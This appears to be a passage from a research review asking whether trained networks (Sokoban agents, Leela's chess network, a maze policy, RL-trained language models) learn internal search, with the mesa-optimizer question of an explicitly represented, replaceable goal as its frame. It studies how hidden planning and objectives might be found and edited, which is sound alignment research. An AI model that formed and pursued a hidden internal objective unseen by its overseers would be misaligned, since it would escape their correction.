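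The evidence therefore counts against a strong version of the argument for unified search, in which general machinery replaces heuristics as models grow. Llama3-70B still uses heuristics for addition, and Claude 3.5 Haiku combines heuristics with features it uses across many tasks. A weaker version, in which one search draws on a growing stock of heuristics, remains possible. But the shared parts that researchers have identified here, such as the features for opposites and the rule for 6 plus 9, transform or look up information without comparing options. Researchers can't distinguish such parts from a shared search using loss curves or measures of overlap. They need to find where a network represents possible moves or goals and test whether changing those representations changes its plan, as some have tried to do in networks that play chess and Sokoban.

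## Which trained networks have learned to plan ahead internally?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Computers can generate hundreds of thousands of different levels, so a network can't rely on memorized moves. The levels are therefore difficult and varied, as the argument for search requires, although they all belong to one game.

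Researchers have looked for plans inside networks trained on Sokoban, chess and mazes. It helps to compare the results on three points: whether the network compares alternatives, as the narrow definition of search requires, whether its method works on problems outside its training range, and whether someone can give it a new goal without retraining it.

### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

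*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sokoban agent built only from standard network parts and trained by reinforcement learning. Many earlier Sokoban agents had some form of planning built into their design. The network is recurrent and keeps an internal state from one move to the next. The best version had three layers and ran through them three times before each move. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99 percent of new levels, while two networks with built-in planning solved 84 and 56 percent.

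A large network without recurrence solved 96 percent of levels, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues looked for other signs of planning in the agent's behaviour. After training on small sets of levels, the agent still did well on new ones, and it could solve levels from a harder class than it had trained on, especially when the network was large. Larger networks therefore don't always generalize worse, although they did in the regression experiments.

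The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured this benefit over the training of a similar network. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without extra time. A "hard" level is one that earlier trained networks had failed to solve, which is not quite the same as one that needs many dependent steps.

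### Reading and changing the plan

These signs could all come from complicated heuristics, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They trained simple probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, many of them trace routes from boxes to targets.

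The researchers then edited this map. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They changed the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route to solve the level.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes a box the long way |
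|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Edits of similar size in random directions worked 28 to 34 percent of the time for walking and 4 to 32 percent for pushing. The agent's moves therefore depend on the map. But the edits changed only the route, and the agent still had to push every box onto a target, so they are evidence that someone can steer its plan but not that someone can replace its goal.

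Bush and colleagues also watched the map develop. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and some changed along the way. In one level, the first plan pushed a box into a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. The network soon replaced this plan with a longer route. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

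Those examples were chosen to illustrate the process, but a further experiment tested it more systematically. In each level, the obvious first push put a box on a target but blocked a corridor that had another box at its far end. The researchers varied how many steps the agent had to stand still before it could act. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed to wait three steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the agent searches backward from the far end of the corridor, because a longer corridor takes more time to cross.

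The network also made plans for levels with five or six boxes, though it had trained on four, and even for levels with no agent on the board. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network planned a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of the five examples shown. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

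### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another network of this design, trained on 900,000 levels. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 "path channels" that hold parts of the plan. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Kernels, small sets of weights that the network applies identically at every square, pass these values between neighbouring squares.

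The network builds a route in roughly this way:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets, and activate a few squares beside them. This starts a route at each end.
2. Extension kernels lengthen the routes one square at a time. Some continue straight ahead, while others pass the value to a channel for a different direction. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.
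3. Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these values back along the route, which erases its last few squares and lets a weaker alternative grow.
4. If routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until the strongest one wins.
5. Other channels pick out the agent's next move from the finished plan.

The researchers tested the third step on a level with 20 squares on each side. One planned route went up, turned right and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back towards an earlier junction, erasing the route, and the plan took the other turning. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan ran straight through it. The same kind of edit in positions from 512 other levels prevented the erasure in 85 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49 percent in channels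 for near-future moves, where negative values also have other uses.

In the fourth step, the network compares alternatives. It represents two possible routes at once, and one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between two of the competing channels, both routes stayed active. But the network doesn't calculate the total length of each route. In one test, they planted two partial routes to the same target, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to fill in, and the network chose the longer one. It normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, even though its training reward included a penalty for every step.

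Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They cite its planning process and the values in its path channels, which work somewhat like scores because targets raise them and walls lower them. The evidence for the planning process is strong, but Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for that is weaker. The values could score how well a route serves the goal of filling targets, but they could also be parts of a procedure that joins boxes to targets without representing that goal separately.

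### Plans that fade on large boards

The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. It could solve the level with the dead end at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40. On the 40 × 40 board, the values in the path channels faded as the route grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. During training, the extension kernels only had to be strong enough for short routes.

Such a failure can happen if, for example, each extension keeps 80 percent of the previous square's value, because only about 3.5 percent is left after 15 squares. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong raises the share kept to 96 percent, which leaves about 54 percent after 15 squares. At 1.4 times the original strength, each extension multiplies the value by 1.12, so the value grows.

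The researchers tried this remedy on the weights that update the internal state. In the detailed account, a factor of 1.2 was enough to solve the 40 × 40 level, while a factor of 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board become chaotic. The paper's main text, however, gives 1.4 as the factor that worked. Even the strengthened network failed on much larger boards. The procedure is therefore general in form, since the same kernels can extend a route anywhere, but training tuned its strength to the distances in its training levels, a limit that a hand-written route planner would not normally have.

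### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network can also choose a move without the search, in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (2024). They used puzzles with one clearly best line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again.

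*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises three kinds of evidence from that study. First, the researchers slightly altered each board and copied the network's activity for one square at a time from the altered board to the original. Copying the activity for the destination of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Second, one attention head carried information from that square back to the destination of the first move, and cutting this connection often made the right answer less likely. Third, probes could read the player's second move from the network's activity. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this test on puzzles the network solves, the probes were right up to 90 percent of the time.

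Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves and found a weak but detectable signal for the fourth. Cruz also tested the network on 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the activity for a square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, even when that square mattered only on the player's second move. This suggests that the network weighs alternatives.

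The mechanism also varies with the position. One attention head matters most when a line ends in checkmate, and another matters more when it doesn't. The first head responds to similar move patterns early and late in a line, so the network does reuse some components. Cruz concludes that we can't tell from the evidence whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

### When look-ahead finds the answer and the network plays something else

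Sandmann and colleagues found that in many puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. They found this by passing the activity after each layer through the network's output stage, to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them, and the look-ahead appeared to work normally.

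In 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers also gave more weight to safety than its earlier ones. To test whether this caused the mistakes, the researchers shifted the activity near the end of the network to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

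With the same change, the network solved another 519 puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which means the change must do more than uncover answers the network had already found. Sacrifices are common in puzzles, so a general push towards attacking play would help solve many of them.

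The training objective doesn't seem to cause these mistakes. Leela's network learns to match the moves that a tree search explores most often, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 percent of its visits went to the right move. The network had probably learned a preference for safety that suits most positions and applied it where it doesn't fit. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's move, and learned heuristics can override it. Leela is also a special case for the argument about training questions, because its training answers came from a search. A network that learns only from right and wrong answers has no search results to imitate.

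### Giving a maze network a new destination

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) is the most direct attempt to change a network's goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a simulated mouse to cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

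They also found 11 channels that track where the cheese is. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went without retraining the network, which resembles changing the destination's coordinates in A*. The control was incomplete because information about the goal was spread over several places in the network, and every new goal was still a square to reach. The edits also don't show that the network compares routes, since a rule for heading towards a marked square could respond in much the same way.

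### How the networks compare

| Network | Does it compare alternatives? | Does it work beyond its training range? | Can someone give it a new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban network | Yes, competing routes suppress each other | Partly: it handles extra boxes and somewhat larger boards, but long plans fade | Only new target squares; the edits changed routes |
| Leela's chess network | Probably, in positions with two good lines | It solves unfamiliar positions, but these studies did not change the rules | Not tested |
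| Maze network | Not shown | Partly: it sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese | Partly, by editing where the cheese appears to be |

No network clearly passes all three tests. The Sokoban network comes closest to searching, but the best evidence for a replaceable goal comes from a network that may not search.

The Sokoban network is retargetable in one limited respect. It uses the same kernels for every box, even though each box has its own destination. But the overall task is always to fill the targets. Researchers could test for broader retargetability by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets, or by trying to make the network keep boxes off the targets. Training did not reward that last ability, because the task never changed.

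### One search or a planner for each game?

Within Sokoban, the planner is fairly unified. It handles all the boxes, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks trained from different starting points. But it is specialized for the game. Its channels represent the four directions of movement, and its kernels encode what happens when a box moves one square. Bush and colleagues call it a domain-specific algorithm that suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points for searching from both ends. They also found preliminary signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that network was trained separately, so the result doesn't show that one planner can serve two games.

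The same is true of the transformers that learned to search graphs. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes ahead, but rhyming is one narrow activity of a general model. To look for a unified search, researchers could train one network on both Sokoban and a game with different moves, then check whether disabling its planner for one game also disables it for the other.

Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues compared the internals of networks trained on few levels with those of networks trained on many, so their studies also don't show how much the variety of levels contributed to the planning they found. Such a comparison would show whether more varied levels make a network more likely to build routes in this way or only make its existing method more reliable.

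### Was recurrence necessary?

A network without recurrence needs a separate copy of its search routine for each time the search calls itself, as Vendrov pointed out. Sokoban offers some evidence that networks can learn such copies. Bush and colleagues examined a non-recurrent network with 24 blocks of layers, each with its own weights. Probes for where boxes would go became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth. The network seemed to plan the boxes' routes first and then the agent's moves. Editing the plan in the first block changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and in two of the four plans they displayed, the network had not found a solution by the tenth block.

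Leela's network isn't recurrent either, and its 15 layers are enough for several moves of look-ahead, so recurrence is probably unnecessary for short plans. The clearest advantage of recurrence is that it gives a network more time to plan, since the network can keep extending a route while the agent stands still.

All these networks also apply the same weights to every square of the board, so a step learned in one corner works in the others. This weight sharing may help a planner form as much as recurrence does. It suits problems that fit on a grid, where the network can represent each part of a plan at the square it refers to. Most questions people ask a language model don't fit on a grid, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

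## What does reinforcement learning on harder questions change in language models?

The networks that learned Sokoban, chess or mazes each faced one kind of problem. Language model training is closer to the situation in the argument for search, because developers train one model on thousands of questions in mathematics, programming and science, and can give it harder ones as it improves. The model writes out its reasoning, so it can search for far longer than a single forward pass allows.

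The method, usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text, or from a model that has also learned to imitate worked solutions. The model makes several attempts at each question. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Nobody marks the reasoning, so any line of thought that ends in the right answer earns the reward.

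### Why the difficulty has to rise in steps

In a common version of the method, called GRPO, the training program compares each attempt with the others on the same question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use its formula to show why very hard questions teach the model nothing. Attempt *i* gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (*s* + ε),

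where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43. Each success then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the question has no effect on what the model learns from reward. The same happens if all eight succeed.

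A model that solves a question once in ten tries has a 57 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. If it solves the question once in a thousand tries, the chance is 0.8 percent. Developers therefore have to keep most questions near the limit of what the model can already do, and make them harder as the model improves.

Partial credit can help models learn to solve questions beyond their current ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks that a model never solved in any of its sampled attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions failed. Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress soon levelled off. When the researchers started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding complete solutions, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went from almost no success to almost complete success.

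Cai and colleagues instead used worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sorted questions by how many attempts the model needed, up to 256, and showed it a few of these solutions for questions near its limit. They then continued with reinforcement learning on questions of suitable difficulty. Across five models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions, so the partial-credit experiment is stronger evidence that reward alone can take a model past its old limit.

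### Does training add skills or sharpen old ones?

Researchers measure such limits with pass@*k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in *k* tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance per try on every question, and training raises this to 60 percent on half the questions but lowers it to zero on the other half.

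| Tries (*k*) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

With one try per question, the trained model does six times as well as the base model, but the base model can solve twice as many questions when given 100 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. During one training run, the share of training questions solved in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

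Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening. By contrast, a model that learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning stayed well ahead of its base model as *k* grew.

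*ProRL* (2025) disputed this, reporting that reinforcement learning can expand the set of solvable problems if it continues for long enough. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including one from a second version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which means answering before the token limit;
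- reliability, which means being right more often among finished answers;
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases.

Where the starting models often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing more answers. This accounted for the ProRL model's entire gain on physics problems at the token limit used in training. Most of the gain was in reliability when the starting models had enough tokens, meaning that the trained models more consistently solved problems the starting models could already sometimes solve. Reach, or solving problems the starting models could not, never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five (3.5 percent) still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers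 or read the solutions.

Yang's starting models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. The test also covered only two subjects, so it weakens ProRL's claim without refuting it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes a middle position. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper nevertheless concludes that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

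The starting point may matter as much as the amount of training. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small version of Go in *Position*, a paper that argues for training models by reward from the beginning. One program learned entirely by reinforcement learning. Another first imitated strong human players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from what it had learned by imitation. The first program won 66 percent of games against the second when the penalty was mild and 92 percent when it was stricter. Reinforcement learning can therefore find strategies that imitation doesn't supply, but such a penalty, which developers of language models often use, may keep it from doing so.

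Sharpening would not rule out a move towards unified search. A base model might contain a general search that it uses in one attempt out of fifty, and training could make it use that search every time. The model would then rely on search far more, but pass@256 would hardly change, because the base model already had a 99 percent chance of using the search at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@*k* measures only which answers a model can reach, so it can't distinguish a search from a heuristic that reaches the same answer.

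### How few decisions account for the gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a model's written solutions training makes a difference. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the trained model preferred a different next token, they inserted that token instead.

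| Who writes the solution | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at about 4% of tokens | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

About 4 percent of the tokens were therefore enough to recover 90 percent of the gain, and the first word alone recovered about a third. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart's level.

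These results suggest that base models already have most of the methods they need, and that training largely teaches them when to use each one. But the 4 percent figure counts words, so it is little evidence of how much computation went into choosing them. The trained model had read everything written so far before each choice, and choosing well between possible next steps in a proof could take a lot of computation. When Zhang and colleagues instead inserted words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, they did not get the same benefit.

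### What the harder questions contribute

Most of these studies compare models before and after training, so they can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of practice. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) varied the difficulty directly. Its problems used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers so that a model could not rely on familiar sums. In half the problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result. In the rest, it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

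The researchers first taught a small language model to solve short problems from worked solutions. Some versions learned only a forward method, which follows the operations in order. Others learned only a backward method, which undoes the operations from the end. A third group learned both methods without being told which suited which problem. The researchers then trained every version with reinforcement learning, on either short or long problems. The table shows the percentage of new long problems each version solved.

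| Methods taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

Training on harder, longer problems raised the backward-only versions from 39 to 96 percent on questions about the starting number, the kind their method suits, but they stayed at about 12 percent on the other kind. More practice on short problems did not improve either method on long ones.

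The versions that could use both methods quickly learned to switch between them, as in the spacecraft example, using the forward method to find results and the backward method to find starting numbers. Harder questions strengthened the two routines and the choice between them, but did not merge them, and no third method appeared. Two routines take up little room, though, and the argument for search concerns a model with hundreds of kinds of problem, where separate routines would take up much more.

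### Learning to combine skills

A model could also become more general by learning to chain its existing skills together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. If *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its last letter, for instance, *g*(*f*("cat")) is "tacc". The model learned the individual functions first. Reinforcement learning on some combinations then enabled it to solve new ones, including chains longer than any in that training. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to predict the same data as text had none of these effects.

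Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *OMEGA*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 mathematics problems at a time and tested it for three kinds of generalization.

| What changes in the test | Example | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of the same kind | Training on shapes in an octagon, testing on a 12-sided polygon | Up 53 points in logic puzzles, but only 8 in geometry |
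| A new combination of skills | Training on common divisors and on roots of polynomials, testing on both together | None for this pair, and small for most others |
| A new strategy | Training on counting case by case, testing where only a cleverer count is practical | Close to zero in most settings |

In one setting, training made the model worse at finding a new strategy. The base model solved about 70 percent of test problems on the rank of a matrix, and training on conventional matrix-rank problems lowered this by 30 percentage points, apparently because the model relied more on the familiar method. Harder training questions did not always help. Accuracy on the hardest common-divisor problems stayed at 3 percent even when training included every level below the hardest.

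The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues trained each skill separately and never rewarded a combination. In a blog post on their experiments, Yuan and colleagues also found that practising individual functions did not teach a model to combine them, but rewarding simple combinations did. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this with pairs of ordinary mathematics problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40 to 69 percent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 percent in one with 30 billion. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills helps less with combinations.

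Krishnamurthy and colleagues found an exception. Their model could solve both kinds of arithmetic problem, but rewarding it for chains of three to five problems had no effect unless it had already seen worked solutions to chains of two. Perhaps it solved the long chains by chance too rarely to learn from its successes. If so, rewarding it for chains of two first might have worked, as it did for Yuan and colleagues.

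Learning to combine skills is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can produce a general procedure. But applying one function to the output of another is a fixed sequence of steps, with no alternatives to compare. Countdown, a number puzzle, comes closer to search. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22 it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. The target is part of the question, so the task is retargetable within its small domain. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and produce expressions with unfamiliar structures. But the models remained weaker on some structures than on others with the same number of nested steps. A procedure that tried all structures equally would not have that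 weakness, so the models had probably learned preferences among them.

### Do checking and backtracking carry over between subjects?

Trained models often stop to check a step, or abandon one approach and try another. This resembles search in the narrow sense. If the same behavior worked in every subject, it could be the single procedure that the argument predicts.

Backtracking includes at least two behaviors. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) describes a range from rechecking one calculation to abandoning a whole approach after a contradiction. Only the second involves choosing between plans. Many of the words that signal backtracking may not mark useful work. When Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics, the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution fell by half, but the model was just as accurate on problems it finished both before and after training.

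Checking can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues examined wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. In about 38 percent of its wrong answers on the easiest problems, the model had found the right answer and then rejected it after further reasoning.

Models also seem to backtrack at the wrong times. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that had learned from a mixture of straightforward and backtracking solutions. Opening words such as "Okay" reliably triggered backtracking and improved results in mathematics. Without such a cue, the style the models used depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. They backtracked on factual questions, where it made results worse, and too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. Backtracking therefore appears across subjects,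 but heuristics seem to trigger it.

Some of the benefit of training on mathematics carries over to physics. Nearly all of Yang's 20 models had trained on mathematics with little or no physics. For 16 of them, the starting model usually finished within the token limit, and all 16 became more reliable on physics, by about 3 points on average. A general habit of careful reasoning could explain the improvement, but so could better algebra, which physics problems also require.

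Unfamiliar programming languages are a tougher test because they keep the logic of a task but remove the familiar code. Han and colleagues asked six language models to write simple programs in two deliberately obscure languages, giving them the full rules and worked examples. Average accuracy was 12 percent in one language and 29 percent in the other. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did much better than the rest overall. But in the harder language, it wrote a working program to print two-letter words only 65.5 percent of the time, and one to sort five items 1 percent of the time.

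The paper concludes that models' reasoning is tied to the forms in which they learned it. The tasks may partly measure the ability to write long, awkward programs, since these languages have so few commands that even sorting requires one. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, a planner that could work from any set of rules should have done better when given the rules.

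Language models can backtrack without writing it out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that go through many internal steps before answering a multiple-choice question. In 32 percent of cases, a model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. In 72 percent of those switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a switch. The paper attributes this to the switching, but the questions that prompt a switch may also differ in other ways.

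### High scores and the methods behind them

Most of these experiments used small models or ones from 2024 and 2025, so weak results such as those in *OMEGA* may not be permanent limits. Sun and colleagues point out that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 had already done very well on olympiad-level mathematics.

However, a high score doesn't show how a model reached it. The model could have used one search that works across mathematics, separate methods for algebra and geometry with a good way of choosing between them, or a huge stock of known techniques that it combines. Size and training data also change between generations of models, along with reinforcement learning.

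Sun and colleagues sorted the steps in DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the rank of a matrix, a task with a standard step-by-step method. On the easiest problems, about 65 percent of the text was calculation. On the hardest, this fell below 40 percent, and guesses about the answer took up more of the text. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those on the easiest problems. The model had partly stopped using the method, but someone who looked only at the final scores would probably have blamed arithmetic mistakes.

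Few researchers have tracked how a language model's internal activity changes during this kind of training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) did this for models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, breaking their activity into recognisable features at each stage. The models' performance improved greatly. The paper attributes this to better use of information already in the question and reports no sign of reasoning that went beyond it. Yang and others tested trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, and models that much larger may change in other ways.
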